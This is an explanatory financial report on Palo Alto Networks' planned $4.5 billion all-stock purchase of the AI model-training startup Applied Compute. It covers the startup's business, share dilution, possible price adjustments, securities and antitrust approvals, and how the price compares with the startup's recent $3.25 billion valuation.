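# The terms and price of Palo Alto Networks' $4.5 billion Applied Compute purchase

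## What did Palo Alto Networks agree to buy?

On 18 November 2026, Palo Alto Networks (2026), a cybersecurity company in Santa Clara, California, announced a definitive agreement to acquire Applied Compute, a San Francisco startup that trains and runs AI models for other businesses. Palo Alto will pay the $4.5 billion price entirely in its own shares. The purchase has not been completed and still needs regulatory clearance, according to *Palo Alto Networks buys AI startup Applied Compute for $4.5bn in stock* (Dina, 2026).

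### Applied Compute and its product

Yash Patil, Rhythm Garg and Linden Li, all former OpenAI researchers, founded Applied Compute, according to Simplicity Digital's *Applied Compute* (2025). They started the company in 2025, and Patil is its chief executive. *Applied Compute*, a profile by the investor Lux Capital, credits the wider team with work on training infrastructure at OpenAI and on data at Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Applied Compute has a few dozen staff, or perhaps closer to a hundred. Nikesh Arora, Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, spoke of "a small team of 100 people" on an earnings call the day the deal was announced, and also said he expected to reach 100 researchers by year-end (Palo Alto Networks, 2026).

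What the startup sells depends on open-weight AI models. A language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private and sell access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so other people can download the model, alter it and run it on machines they choose. They must still follow the license. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, advises confirming that the license permits fine-tuning, redistribution of the altered weights and products built on the model.

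Post-training is further training that adapts a trained model to particular tasks or data. Applied Compute relies heavily on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Inference is running the finished model to produce answers. Models read and write text in tokens, fragments often about the length of a short word, and providers usually charge for inference by the token.

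Applied Compute's *Automating Merchant Onboarding at DoorDash* (2026) describes how DoorDash, the food-delivery company, went through the whole sequence. DoorDash already had an AI system that turned photos and PDFs of restaurant menus into structured listings. It handled most menus but did badly on a long tail of messy ones. DoorDash's own experts disagreed about how to structure a menu, but they agreed much more readily on whether a finished listing was accurate. The two companies therefore started by building an automated grader, which they tuned until it matched the verdicts of DoorDash's quality reviewers and gave consistent scores on repeated runs. Then they tried several base models and trained one to correct the existing system's errors, using the grader's score as the reward.

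Before the launch, human reviewers compared menus from the old and new systems on a large sample of real traffic. The share of low-quality menus fell by roughly 30 percent. This is a relative figure given without a base rate, so it could mean a fall from 10 percent of menus to 7 or from 1 percent to 0.7. Applied Compute delivered the new system as a software library that fitted into DoorDash's code, and DoorDash now uses the model on all its US menu traffic. Applied Compute did not name the base model it chose.

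It did name one in its work for Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026) describes post-training GLM-5.1, a Chinese open-weight model, on Harvey's public benchmark of more than 1,250 legal tasks, some with over 200,000 tokens of source documents. Each task has a checklist of criteria. On held-out tasks, the share of criteria the model met rose from 85.3 to 91.3 percent, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then among the strongest closed models. The share of tasks on which it met every criterion, which a lawyer would probably care about more, rose from 5.9 to 12.6 percent, still behind Opus 4.8.

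Applied Compute also pitches lower costs. Harvey, a prominent customer, later reported that a model it had trained with Applied Compute for bulk document review beat the strongest alternatives on answer and citation quality, at roughly one-tenth of the cost per answer. But Applied Compute is only one of several contractors Harvey uses. Harvey trained its main legal model, Tenet, with a rival supplier, Fireworks, and gave other parts of the research to two more firms.

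Much of this work began as custom projects. On 25 August 2026 Applied Compute (2026) opened its internal tools to outside teams as the Applied Compute Agent Cloud, or AC2, in private beta. A customer picks an open model, trains it with its own data and grader, and deploys it on dedicated computing capacity. The customer can then collect users' corrections and use them in the next round of training. When a better open model appears, the customer can switch to it without rebuilding the rest. Applied Compute said its researchers had used the platform to build models for companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Cognition, Mercor, DoorDash and Harvey.

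Some customers buy something narrower. Clay, a sales-software company, had Applied Compute train a router, a small system that sends each request to the model that suits it best. In a testimonial on Applied Compute's home page, *The Best AI is Built, Not Bought*, Clay's head of AI says the router cut inference costs by up to 47 percent. The sample router on the same page includes OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra and two other models, so Applied Compute's business does not depend on customers giving up closed models altogether.

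### Palo Alto Networks

Palo Alto is far larger than Applied Compute, with revenue of $3.44 billion in the quarter that ended on 31 October 2026. At that pace, Applied Compute's sales of about $100 million a year would add less than 1 percent. About two-thirds of the revenue, $2.3 billion, came from network and AI security, the segment that includes firewalls and their cloud-based equivalents. A second segment, Cortex, sells software that security teams use to detect and investigate attacks. The third, Idira, controls which people and programs may log in to which systems. Palo Alto built Idira on CyberArk, which it bought earlier in 2026 for $25 billion (Alspach, 2026, *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth*).

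Arora, Palo Alto's chairman and chief executive, told analysts that the company first wanted to train models for its own security products. He said it looked at nine possible providers and found Applied Compute the best at training. Palo Alto's shares trade on Nasdaq under the ticker PANW, with a second listing in Tel Aviv.

Palo Alto expects to complete the purchase between 1 February and 30 April 2027, in the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year. That fiscal year runs from 1 August 2026 to 31 July 2027.

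### From founding to signing

Signing commits the two sides to terms, and at closing ownership passes and the sellers are paid. Palo Alto Networks closed its purchase of Portkey, another AI company, on 29 May 2026, about a month after announcing the agreement on 30 April. For Applied Compute, it expects to wait roughly two and a half to five and a half months, during which the startup remains a separate company.

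Palo Alto Networks is buying all of Applied Compute. Before the sale, Applied Compute raised money through funding rounds, in which investors buy new shares that make up a small part of a private company. The price per share in a round implies a value for the whole company.

Palo Alto's finance chief, Dipak Golechha, used two different measures for Applied Compute's sales. The $100 million that the company has reached is "annualized revenue", or run-rate revenue, which scales revenue from a recent period up to a year. A startup that bills $8.3 million in one month has a run-rate of about $100 million, whatever it billed in earlier months. The $1 billion that he expects Applied Compute to add by fiscal 2029 is annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions and other repeating contracts in force on a given date. AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI training and inference infrastructure*,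 a profile from August 2026, describes a business that combines consulting services with charges for compute. Consulting projects end, and compute charges rise and fall with use, so some of the $100 million may not count as recurring.

The main dates are these:

- 2025: Patil, Garg and Li found Applied Compute.
- Early November 2025: the company launches publicly with $80 million from Benchmark, Sequoia, Lux Capital and others, as Chowdhry (2025), in *Applied Compute Launches with $80 Million To Build Specific Intelligence*, reported.
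- 8 April 2026: Applied Compute announces a further $80 million. The venture firm Kleiner Perkins leads the round, which values the company at $1.3 billion with the new money included.
- August 2026: press reports put run-rate revenue at $50 million and describe talks about a new round at a valuation of about $3 billion. AC2 opens in private beta on 25 August.
- Early November 2026: Applied Compute raises $350 million at a $3.25 billion valuation and says that its run-rate revenue has reached $100 million, double the figure reported in August.
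- 18 November 2026: Palo Alto announces the $4.5 billion agreement 25 minutes before its earnings call begins. The Wall Street Journal had broken the news minutes earlier.
- 23 November 2026: Palo Alto's list of press releases, current to this date, includes no notice of completion.
- 1 February to 30 April 2027: Palo Alto expects to close.

### Staff and customers after closing

Patil will become Palo Alto's co-chief AI officer when the deal closes. The researchers will work on both Palo Alto's own products and Applied Compute's existing business. Arora said Palo Alto was already training models for more than 35 specialized security uses in its products. Applied Compute will keep serving its customers, Dina reported, while Palo Alto sells the platform to its own customers, including nearly 70,000 buyers of network security. Palo Alto plans to offer the models in the public cloud and in "sovereign"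 environments, meaning computing systems that stay under the customer's control.

Arora presented the change of owner as a relief to customers. On the call, he described a text message from a chief executive who had met the Applied Compute team that morning. The executive had worried about entrusting a large application to such a small company, but felt reassured with Palo Alto behind it. This is a single anecdote from the buyer. Citi analyst Fatima Boolani raised the possibility on the same call that Palo Alto, which has sold security to all sides of the AI industry, could now compete with some of its own customers and partners.

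At closing, Palo Alto would get Applied Compute's team, platform and customer relationships and, by Golechha's account, about $500 million in cash and prepaid computing capacity. The purchase doesn't include the customers' models, because Applied Compute promises on its home page that each customer owns the model it trains. A customer that dislikes the new owner could in principle move its weights to another host, though it would have to replace the researchers and the training software.

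## How does the all-stock payment work, and what can still change it?

Palo Alto Networks will pay for Applied Compute by issuing new shares to the startup's owners, who will have to sell them if they want cash. The companies converted the headline dollar price into a number of shares using a reference price of $337.16 per Palo Alto share, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). That page summarizes the 8-K that Palo Alto filed on 18 November 2026. US-listed companies use 8-Ks to report major events to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator.

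A language model wrote the summary, and the website advises readers to check it against the original. The summary's earnings figures match those in Chowdhary (2026), *Palo Alto Networks Buying AI Startup for $4.5 Billion*, which is some reassurance, but Chowdhary does not mention the $337.16 figure.

The reference price is a 15-day volume-weighted average price (VWAP), an average in which large trades count for more than small ones. If one million shares trade at $330 and three million at $340, the simple average is $335, but the VWAP is $337.50. Negotiators like these averages because a single unusual day of trading has little effect on the result.

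### Share count and dilution

Dividing $4.5 billion by $337.16 gives about 13.35 million shares. Palo Alto had 821 million shares outstanding on 11 November, so the new shares would bring the total to about 834 million, and Applied Compute's owners would hold 1.6 percent of the enlarged company. An investor who owned 1 percent of Palo Alto before the deal would own 0.984 percent after it.

The 821 million share count excludes employee awards that have not yet become shares. Palo Alto's net income for the quarter was $482 million, or $0.57 per diluted share, which implies roughly 846 million shares with those awards included. Using that count, the dilution is a little under 1.6 percent.

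Dilution lowers a shareholder's percentage stake, but it costs the shareholder money only if Applied Compute turns out to be worth less than Palo Alto paid. At the reference price of $337.16, Palo Alto's 821 million existing shares were worth about $277 billion. If Applied Compute is worth $4.5 billion, each of the combined company's 834 million shares is still worth $337.16. If it proved worthless, each share would be worth about $331.77, a loss of $5.39. That is the most existing shareholders could lose per share on the purchase price itself, although Palo Alto could lose more by spending heavily on the business afterwards.

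Palo Alto could offset part of the dilution by buying back its own shares. It has extended a $1 billion buyback authorization to 31 December 2027, according to secwatch.observer. At the reference price, $1 billion would buy just under 3 million shares, or 22 percent of the number it plans to issue. The authorization does not require Palo Alto to buy any shares.

### Fixed share count or fixed dollar value?

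Palo Alto's share price will move in the months between signing and closing. Buyers and sellers usually handle this in one of two ways. They can fix the number of shares at signing, so that the value of the payment rises and falls with the buyer's share price. Or they can fix the dollar value, here $4.5 billion, and calculate the number of shares from a price close to the closing date.

The table applies both methods to three possible prices at closing, before any other adjustment.

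| Palo Alto share price at closing | Shares issued, fixed count | Value, fixed count | Shares issued, fixed value | Value, fixed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300.00 | 13.35 million | $4.0 billion | 15.0 million | $4.5 billion |
| $337.16 | 13.35 million | $4.5 billion | 13.35 million | $4.5 billion |
| $375.00 | 13.35 million | $5.0 billion | 12.0 million | $4.5 billion |

If the number of shares is fixed, the sellers bear the risk of price changes, and each $1 change in Palo Alto's share price changes what they receive by about $13 million. If the dollar value is fixed, Palo Alto's existing shareholders bear that risk. Their dilution would be 1.8 percent at a share price of $300 and 1.4 percent at $375, a small difference for a company of Palo Alto's size. Over the same price range, a fixed number of shares would be worth between $4.0 billion and $5.0 billion, a very large difference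 for Applied Compute's owners.

Some contracts combine the methods in a collar, which holds the dollar value constant only while the share price stays within a band. Suppose the band ran 10 percent either side of the reference price, from about $303 to $371. At $300 the sellers would receive 14.8 million shares, the number set at the bottom of the band, worth about $4.45 billion. At $375 they would receive 12.1 million, the number set at the top, worth about $4.55 billion.

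The secwatch.observer summary gives the dollar amount and the reference price, but not whether Palo Alto will issue a fixed number of shares or shares worth a fixed dollar amount. The phrase "all-stock deal valued at $4.5 billion", which Chowdhary and other reporters used, fits either one. A fixed number looks more likely because the companies had a reference price, exact to the cent, by the day of the announcement, and they would need one to set the number of shares at signing. If the dollar value were fixed, the number of shares would normally depend on an average share price from early 2027, which nobody can know yet. But Palo Alto may have used a recent average only to estimate the share issue for its filing, with the final number still to be set. Until the company publishes the deal's wording, the fixed number is an inference.

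If it is right, the sellers may already be ahead. The 8-K's file name contains the date 17 November, which in SEC filings normally marks the earliest event reported. The two sides therefore probably signed the day before they announced the deal, and the 15-day average probably ended by then. If so, the average excludes the next day's trading. *Palo Alto Networks bets $4.5B on AI startup Applied Compute* (Riley, 2026) reported that Palo Alto's shares rose nearly 10 percent in that day's regular session and more than 8 percent in late trading. A share price 8 percent above the reference price would make 13.35 million shares worth $4.86 billion. But the price on the day of closing will matter far more than the price in November, and even a fixed dollar value would protect the sellers only until closing, because after that they own ordinary Palo Alto shares.

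The choice also affects Palo Alto's accounts. Under US accounting rules, a buyer that pays in shares records the purchase at the market price of those shares on the closing date. With a fixed count and a $375 share price, Palo Alto would record a purchase of about $5.0 billion. Most of the extra $500 million would probably go into goodwill, the part of a purchase price that the buyer cannot assign to specific assets. A figure other than $4.5 billion in Palo Alto's accounts would not necessarily mean that the companies had renegotiated.

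### What "subject to adjustments" could mean

Chowdhary reported that the $4.5 billion is "subject to adjustments" but did not say which ones. The detail is probably missing because Palo Alto did not report the purchase under Item 1.01 of the 8-K, where companies must describe the main terms of major contracts outside their ordinary business. secwatch.observer lists five items in the filing, and Item 1.01 is not among them. Palo Alto presumably judged that a purchase worth 1.6 percent of its market value was too small to require that disclosure.

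What follows in this part is therefore general practice in purchases of private companies, and the Applied Compute agreement may differ. Buyers and sellers commonly adjust the price for four things:

- Cash. The buyer often pays extra for money in the target's bank accounts at closing, since it will own that money afterwards.
- Debt. The buyer subtracts loans and similar obligations, which it will have to repay.
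- Deal costs. The buyer subtracts any unpaid fees that the target owes its bankers and lawyers, along with bonuses that the sale itself triggers.
- Working capital. This is roughly what customers owe the company plus other short-term assets, minus its short-term bills. The two sides set a normal level in advance, and the price moves by the difference. Without this clause, sellers could collect payments early, delay paying suppliers and keep the benefit.

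Movements in Palo Alto's share price don't change a fixed share count, but these dollar adjustments can, because the parties to an all-stock deal can convert them into shares at the reference price. For example, if Applied Compute's working capital were $5 million below the agreed level, the sellers would receive about 14,800 fewer shares.

Cash is probably the adjustment to watch, because Applied Compute would bring about $500 million in cash and prepaid computing capacity. If the $4.5 billion covers those assets, Palo Alto gets them at no additional charge. If it excludes cash, the sellers could receive more shares in return for it. If the whole $500 million were added to the price, Palo Alto would issue another 1.48 million shares, an increase of 11 percent. That is unlikely, because prepaid computing is not cash, and contracts usually treat it as part of working capital or leave it out.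 Applied Compute will also spend some of the money before closing, since training models is expensive and a startup that has just raised $350 million presumably planned to use it.

The calculation is normally done twice. A few days before closing, the seller sends the buyer an estimate, and the buyer pays based on it. The buyer then has perhaps two or three months to check the figures against the closing accounts, and an independent accountant settles any dispute. The final number of shares may therefore not be known until some time after the sale closes.

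Most merger agreements also include an adjustment for changes to the buyer's stock, such as a split. If Palo Alto split each share in two before closing, it would issue about 26.7 million shares at a reference price of $168.58, and neither side would gain or lose from the split.

An acquisition price can also include an earnout, an extra payment that the sellers receive only if the business later meets agreed goals. Neither Golechha nor the press reports tied the payment to his forecast of more than $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by fiscal 2029, which would be an obvious goal for an earnout.

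### Employee awards, retention pay and held-back shares

Startups pay their staff partly in options and shares that vest, meaning employees earn them by staying for a set time. A buyer has to decide what happens to awards that have not vested when the deal closes. It commonly replaces them with awards in its own stock that vest on the same schedule, and it may or may not count them in the headline price.

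When Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy the software company Chronosphere for $3.35 billion in 2025, it announced that it would pay "in cash and replacement equity awards", so the total included awards for employees. The reports on Applied Compute describe the $4.5 billion only as stock, so it could cover every share and option in the company, vested or not, which is how buyers of startups often quote a price, or only what the owners hold outright at closing.

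If the total includes unvested awards, Palo Alto will issue fewer than 13.35 million shares at closing and the rest over several years, as employees earn them. It may never issue some of those shares, because employees who leave early usually forfeit unearned awards. If replacement awards are not part of the total, the purchase costs Palo Alto more than $4.5 billion and dilutes its shareholders a little further.

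Retention pay raises the same problem. Palo Alto wants the researchers at least as much as the software, and buyers in that position often grant new stock awards to people who agree to stay. A hypothetical $300 million in grants would add about 890,000 shares at the reference price. Buyers also sometimes ask founders to put part of their own sale proceeds on a vesting schedule, so a founder who resigns after six months forfeits the shares that haven't vested. This arrangement requires no additional shares. Palo Alto has not disclosed whether it negotiated either arrangement with Patil, Garg and Li.

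Palo Alto will have to split the replacement awards in its accounts. The part that employees earned through work before closing counts toward the purchase price, while the part they earn afterwards is pay, which Palo Alto will report as an expense in later years. Accurate figures for what Applied Compute cost could therefore differ by a large sum, depending on whether they include that pay.

Buyers of private companies also often hold back some of the payment for about a year, in case the sellers' statements about the business prove false. The holdback was long typically around 10 percent, but it is now often much smaller because many buyers insure against the same risk. A 10 percent holdback here would be about 1.3 million shares, which the sellers would own in principle but could not access. It is unknown whether Palo Alto will hold back any shares.

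### Why the shares are unregistered

Palo Alto reported the share issue under Item 3.02 of the 8-K, which covers unregistered sales of stock. A company that sells its shares in the United States must register the sale with the SEC, which involves publishing a long disclosure document, unless an exemption applies. For a large company, Item 3.02 applies to unregistered sales of at least 1 percent of its outstanding shares. The Applied Compute issue is well above that threshold, which for Palo Alto is about 8.2 million shares.

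The likely exemption is the one for private placements, which are sales to a limited group of investors whom the law presumes can look after themselves. Applied Compute's main owners, its founders and venture capital firms, fit that description well, but some of its employees may not. The most common version of the exemption lets a company sell to any number of accredited investors, who meet tests of income or wealth, but to no more than 35 other people. Buyers sometimes pay cash to small shareholders who fail the tests. For employee options, they can use the SEC's short registration form for staff awards.

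Unregistered shares carry the same votes and dividends as other shares, but recipients cannot immediately sell them on Nasdaq. Under the SEC's Rule 144, if the company is up to date with its public reports, holders must normally wait six months from when they acquire the shares, which here means from closing. If Palo Alto closes on 1 February 2027, they could begin selling on about 1 August. If it closes on 30 April, they would wait until the end of October.

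During those months, Applied Compute's owners would be exposed to changes in Palo Alto's share price, whichever method the companies used to set the share count. If the price fell by a fifth, an owner who received $10 million in stock at closing could sell it for only $8 million. Palo Alto can shorten the wait by registering the sellers' resales after closing, as venture investors often ask. For a large, established company, that registration takes effect as soon as it files the form. Palo Alto could also have required a longer wait by contract, but it is not public whether the deal includes either term.

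Executives and others who control a company face further limits under Rule 144. In any three months, they can sell no more than 1 percent of the company's shares or its average weekly trading volume, whichever is greater. Patil may fall into this group as co-chief AI officer. But 1 percent of Palo Alto after the deal would be about 8.3 million shares, more than 60 percent of the shares it plans to issue for Applied Compute, so the cap would hardly restrict his sales. The company's own rules on when insiders may trade would probably restrict him more.

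Payment in stock may at least defer taxes for owners who cannot sell their new shares at once. If the deal qualifies as a tax-free reorganization under US law, owners who exchange Applied Compute shares for Palo Alto shares will owe no capital gains tax until they sell the new shares. If they were paid in cash, they would owe the tax for the year of the acquisition. Neither company has said publicly how it expects the exchange to be taxed.

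### Who has to approve the deal?

Palo Alto's shareholders probably do not need to vote. Nasdaq generally requires a vote when a listed company pays for an acquisition by issuing new shares equal to 20 percent or more of its existing shares. For Palo Alto, that threshold is about 164 million shares, twelve times the planned number. Even with the payment fixed at $4.5 billion, its share price would have to fall to about $27 before the deal required that many shares. Nasdaq applies a stricter test when the buyer's own directors, officers or large shareholders have a significant stake in the target, but nobody has reported such a stake.

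State corporate law is unlikely to add a requirement that Palo Alto's public shareholders vote. Palo Alto is a Delaware corporation, and buyers usually make this kind of purchase by merging a new subsidiary with the target. Palo Alto itself would then cast the buyer's vote, as the subsidiary's shareholder.

Applied Compute's shareholders have to approve a merger, but in a venture-backed company a few investors and founders often hold enough votes to do so in writing, sometimes within hours of signing. Startup financing contracts commonly require smaller shareholders to accept the deal. Shareholders without that obligation can usually ask a court to determine the fair value of their shares and demand that amount in cash. Many buyers insist on the right to withdraw if too many shareholders do this.

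### Antitrust clearance and the closing date

The main outside approval is clearance under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act (HSR), the US law on advance notice of large mergers. It applies to most purchases above a threshold, now a little over $130 million. Both companies send information about themselves and the deal to the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, then wait 30 days. If neither agency acts in that time, the companies may close the deal.

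An agency that wants a closer look issues a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data. The companies then cannot close the deal until 30 days after both have complied, and complying can take months. In recent years the agencies have issued second requests in about 2 or 3 percent of the deals they review, though large deals receive them more often. To block a merger, an agency has to persuade a court.

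Palo Alto expects to close the deal between 1 February and 30 April 2027, which leaves time for an ordinary review. Merger agreements often give the parties about ten business days to file, which would mean early December. The 30-day waiting period would then end in early January. If the agencies needed a little more time, Palo Alto could withdraw its filing and refile, a common step that restarts the 30 days and would extend the review into early February. A second request would put closing by the end of April in serious doubt.

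Palo Alto sells security and Applied Compute trains models, so the deal removes no obvious competitor. The agencies could still ask whether Palo Alto might use its position in security to favor Applied Compute's platform over those of rivals such as Fireworks. That seems a weak basis for a challenge, because many companies offer to train and run open-weight models, and Applied Compute's share of that market must be small at $100 million a year in sales.

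While they wait, the companies must act as separate businesses. Palo Alto can plan the integration, but it cannot set Applied Compute's prices or decide which customers it accepts. The fine for taking control too early is more than $50,000 a day.

Chowdhary also mentioned "customary closing conditions". These usually require that no court has blocked the deal, that each side's statements about itself are still broadly true, and that the target has not suffered a severe and lasting decline. Buyers who mainly want the staff often add a condition that named people, or a minimum share of the team, still work there at closing. A fall in the buyer's share price does not normally let the sellers withdraw. If Palo Alto's shares dropped to $250 and the share count was fixed, Applied Compute's owners would probably have to accept stock worth $3.3 billion, unless they had negotiated a minimum value.

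Either side can usually withdraw from an acquisition that has not closed by a set date, often six to twelve months after signing. Some buyers also agree to pay a fee if antitrust objections stop the purchase. Public accounts of this deal mention neither a deadline nor a fee.

### How Palo Alto paid for CyberArk

Unlike this deal, Palo Alto's largest acquisition, CyberArk, combined cash and stock. CyberArk shareholders received $45 in cash and 2.2005 Palo Alto shares for each share they held, according to Security Systems News' *Palo Alto Networks announces agreement to acquire CyberArk*. Both companies' boards approved the terms unanimously, according to Quartr's *Palo Alto Networks (PANW) M&A Announcement summary*.

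CyberArk's shareholders were due 2.2005 Palo Alto shares for each of their own, a fixed exchange ratio that works like a fixed share count. With Palo Alto's shares at $200, roughly their price before news of the talks came out in July 2025, they would receive $45 in cash plus $440 in stock, or $485, per CyberArk share. At $150, they would receive $375. A 25 percent fall in Palo Alto's shares would therefore cut the payment by 23 percent. The cash gave CyberArk's owners only slight protection, and Applied Compute's owners would have none under a fixed share count.

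CyberArk's shares traded on Nasdaq and had thousands of owners, which ruled out a private placement. Palo Alto registered the new shares, and most CyberArk shareholders could sell theirs as soon as they received them. The sale needed a CyberArk shareholder vote and clearance from regulators. It closed on 11 February 2026, according to a Palo Alto filing, a little over six months after the announcement.

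The CyberArk deal also diluted shareholders far more. Palo Alto earned $334 million, or $0.47 per diluted share, in the quarter to October 2025, according to secwatch.observer. That implies roughly 711 million shares, including employee awards, compared with 846 million a year later. The increase of about 135 million is ten times the number of shares Palo Alto plans to issue for Applied Compute, and CyberArk probably accounts for most of it.

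Palo Alto's deals for Applied Compute and CyberArk use a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) for different purposes. The Applied Compute deal uses the VWAP of Palo Alto's own shares to convert the dollar price into a number of shares. Palo Alto used CyberArk's VWAP to show how generous its offer was, putting the premium at 26 percent over the average for the ten days to 25 July 2025, before reports of the talks pushed CyberArk's share price up. Nobody can calculate such a premium for Applied Compute because its shares have never traded on an exchange. The closest substitute is the price investors paid in its funding round two weeks before the sale.

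## How big was the jump from the $3.25 billion valuation?

Palo Alto Networks agreed to pay $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, $1.25 billion (38 percent) more than the valuation the startup had announced about two weeks earlier. Globes' *With $4.5b acquisition, Palo Alto provides big returns for Casspi* (2026) gives the same percentage, while Dina rounded it to "almost 40%". Other reasonable calculations put the increase as low as 25 percent or well above 40, depending on whether the $3.25 billion valuation includes the new investors' money and on how one treats the startup's cash. The two-week gap is misleading because the $3.25 billion price was public by early September.

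### The funding rounds

Applied Compute raised money four times before the sale.

| Made public | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $20 million (or $17 million) | $100 million | Benchmark |
| October 2025 | $80 million, probably including the June money | About $500 million, unconfirmed | Not disclosed |
| April 2026 | $80 million | $1.3 billion post-money | Kleiner Perkins |
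| November 2026 | $350 million | $3.25 billion | Elad Gil |

Reports differ on how much Applied Compute raised in its first round. Konrad (2025), in *Scoop*, reported that the company had raised $20 million at a $100 million valuation, in a round led by Victor Lazarte, a partner at the venture firm Benchmark. Globes puts the amount at $17 million and calls it a seed round, the usual name for a startup's first. The company has not resolved the discrepancy, but the $3 million difference does not affect the later comparison.

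The October 2025 valuation is less certain. Applied Compute announced the $80 million on 29 October without disclosing a valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Former OpenAI researchers launch Applied Compute with $80M in funding* (2025). The $500 million figure comes from The Information, a technology news site, which reported a month earlier that the founders were in talks at that price. Globes later treated it as the valuation of a completed round. That may be right, since some investors had already offered to invest at $500 million in June, but the talks could have ended at a different price.

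The $80 million probably wasn't all new money either. In April 2026, Applied Compute announced another $80 million and put its total funding at $160 million (*The Advantage You Own*, 2026). It had therefore raised $80 million before April, so the October investors probably contributed about $60 million on top of the $20 million from June.

Globes omits the April round, so the valuation appears to rise from $500 million to $3.25 billion in one step. The startup's law firm, Latham & Watkins (2026), confirmed the April round's size, its $1.3 billion valuation and Kleiner Perkins as lead investor.

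Elad Gil, who invests in startups through his own funds, led the $350 million round in November. Bipsiq's *Applied Compute Raises $350 Million at $3.25 Billion Valuation* (2026) lists 17 other investors, including Kleiner Perkins, Lux Capital, Hanabi Capital, Nvidia, the investment firm Blackstone, the venture arms of Shopify and HubSpot, and Swish, an Israeli venture firm. It does not list Benchmark or Sequoia, which backed Applied Compute in 2025.

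Some of these investors had other interests in the company. Gil already owned shares by April, so a higher price in November raised the reported value of his earlier stake, although he also paid that price for his new shares. Shopify is also a customer of Applied Compute, and a customer may accept a somewhat higher price than a purely financial investor would if the investment helps secure a supplier.

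Palo Alto's price is a modest increase compared with those in earlier rounds. The valuation rose about fivefold between June and October 2025, if the $500 million figure is right, then 2.6-fold by April 2026 and another 2.5-fold by November. Palo Alto's offer is less than 1.4 times the $3.25 billion valuation.

### Does $3.25 billion include the new money?

A pre-money valuation is the value investors and founders put on a startup before a new investment. The post-money valuation adds that investment. Together AI, which also runs open-weight models for businesses, raised $800 million in July 2026 at a post-money valuation of $8.3 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). Its pre-money valuation was therefore $7.5 billion, and the new investors received 9.6 percent of the company ($800 million divided by $8.3 billion).

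Applied Compute's $350 million could fit either definition:

- If $3.25 billion is post-money, the company was worth $2.9 billion before the round, and the new investors bought 10.8 percent of it.
- If $3.25 billion is pre-money, the company was worth $3.6 billion after the round, and the new investors bought 9.7 percent.

The post-money valuation is the right one to compare with the purchase price, because Palo Alto is buying a company that has already received the investors' money. If $3.25 billion is the post-money valuation, the jump is 38 percent. If it is the pre-money valuation, the post-money valuation is $3.6 billion, and the jump is $900 million, or 25 percent.

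The $3.25 billion valuation is very probably post-money, though reports of the round don't specify. Webrazzi's *Applied Compute, 3,25 milyar dolar değerleme üzerinden 350 milyon dolar yatırım aldı* (2026), for example, says only that the company raised the money at that valuation. US startups usually announce the post-money figure, partly because it is larger, and Applied Compute did so in April. Latham & Watkins called the April figure simply a "valuation" in its summary and specified "post-money" only in the text below, so the word has been used without qualification for this company's post-money valuation before. Law360's *Latham-Led AI Startup Valued At $3.25B After Funding Round* also describes the company as reaching $3.25 billion "after securing $350 million".

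An earlier report weakly supports the same conclusion. Open Source For You's *Applied Compute In Talks For US$3 Billion Valuation* described negotiations at about $3 billion and said it was unclear whether that included the new money. If it didn't, a pre-money valuation of $2.9 billion would fit, since adding $350 million gives exactly $3.25 billion. But the negotiators could also have started with a post-money valuation of $3 billion and raised it.

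### Removing the cash

Both figures include cash, which is worth the same to almost any owner, so removing it shows how much more Palo Alto agreed to pay for the business itself. Subtracting $350 million from each figure leaves the dollar gap unchanged but makes the percentage increase larger, because the starting figure is smaller.

| Calculation | If $3.25 billion is post-money | If $3.25 billion is pre-money |
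|---|---|---|
| Headline prices | 4.50 / 3.25: 38% | 4.50 / 3.60: 25% |
| Without $350 million in cash | 4.15 / 2.90: 43% | 4.15 / 3.25: 28% |
| Without $500 million in cash and prepaid computing | 4.00 / 2.75: 45% | 4.00 / 3.10: 29% |

The second row assumes that Applied Compute still has all $350 million at closing and that the $4.5 billion price includes it. The third row uses the roughly $500 million in cash and prepaid computing capacity that Palo Alto's finance chief expects to come with the company, and assumes that Applied Compute already had the same amount after the November round. That is doubtful, because the startup had raised only about $510 million in total. It would have to have spent very little of that or received large advance payments from customers.

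The jump would be larger if Applied Compute spent some of the new money before closing. If it spent $100 million, Palo Alto would receive $250 million in cash and pay $4.25 billion for the rest of the company. That is 47 percent more than the $2.9 billion at which investors valued the business in the round. This calculation assumes the spending added no value, though some of it would presumably have paid for better models or more customers.

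The size of the jump also depends on the contract's price adjustments. If the $4.5 billion excludes cash, and the sellers receive extra shares for the cash the company holds, the price of the business rose 55 percent, from $2.9 billion to $4.5 billion.

All these figures assume the payment is worth $4.5 billion. If the number of shares is fixed and Palo Alto's share price falls to about $243 by closing, the headline jump from $3.25 billion would disappear.

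### Was the gap really two weeks?

The $3.25 billion valuation was at least 69 days old when Palo Alto announced the purchase on 18 November. Applied Compute had announced the round by 2 November, 16 days earlier, but investors agree on a price well before a startup announces a round. Nieva (2026), in *Tre ex ricercatori di OpenAI vogliono rendere l’IA più economica*, reported on 10 September that Applied Compute was seeking $350 million at that valuation, the same terms it announced in November.

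It may have been even older. *Three OpenAI Kids and the Open Source Gold Rush*, an anonymous timeline, says the company confirmed talks on those terms 15 months after its May 2025 incorporation, which would be around August 2026.

The previous round followed a similar schedule. Shopifreaks' *Applied Compute talks $1.3B valuation with Kleiner Perkins* (2026) described that deal on 21 January, and Applied Compute announced it 11 weeks later, on 8 April. In both cases, investors already knew the valuation by the time the company published it.

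The date the November investors signed and paid is not public. In a typical round, the lead investor and the founders first sign a short, mostly non-binding outline of the terms. Lawyers then spend some weeks on the full contracts, and the investors pay when everyone signs them. The startup can announce the round that day or wait months, so Gil and the others could have paid in September or only at the end of October.

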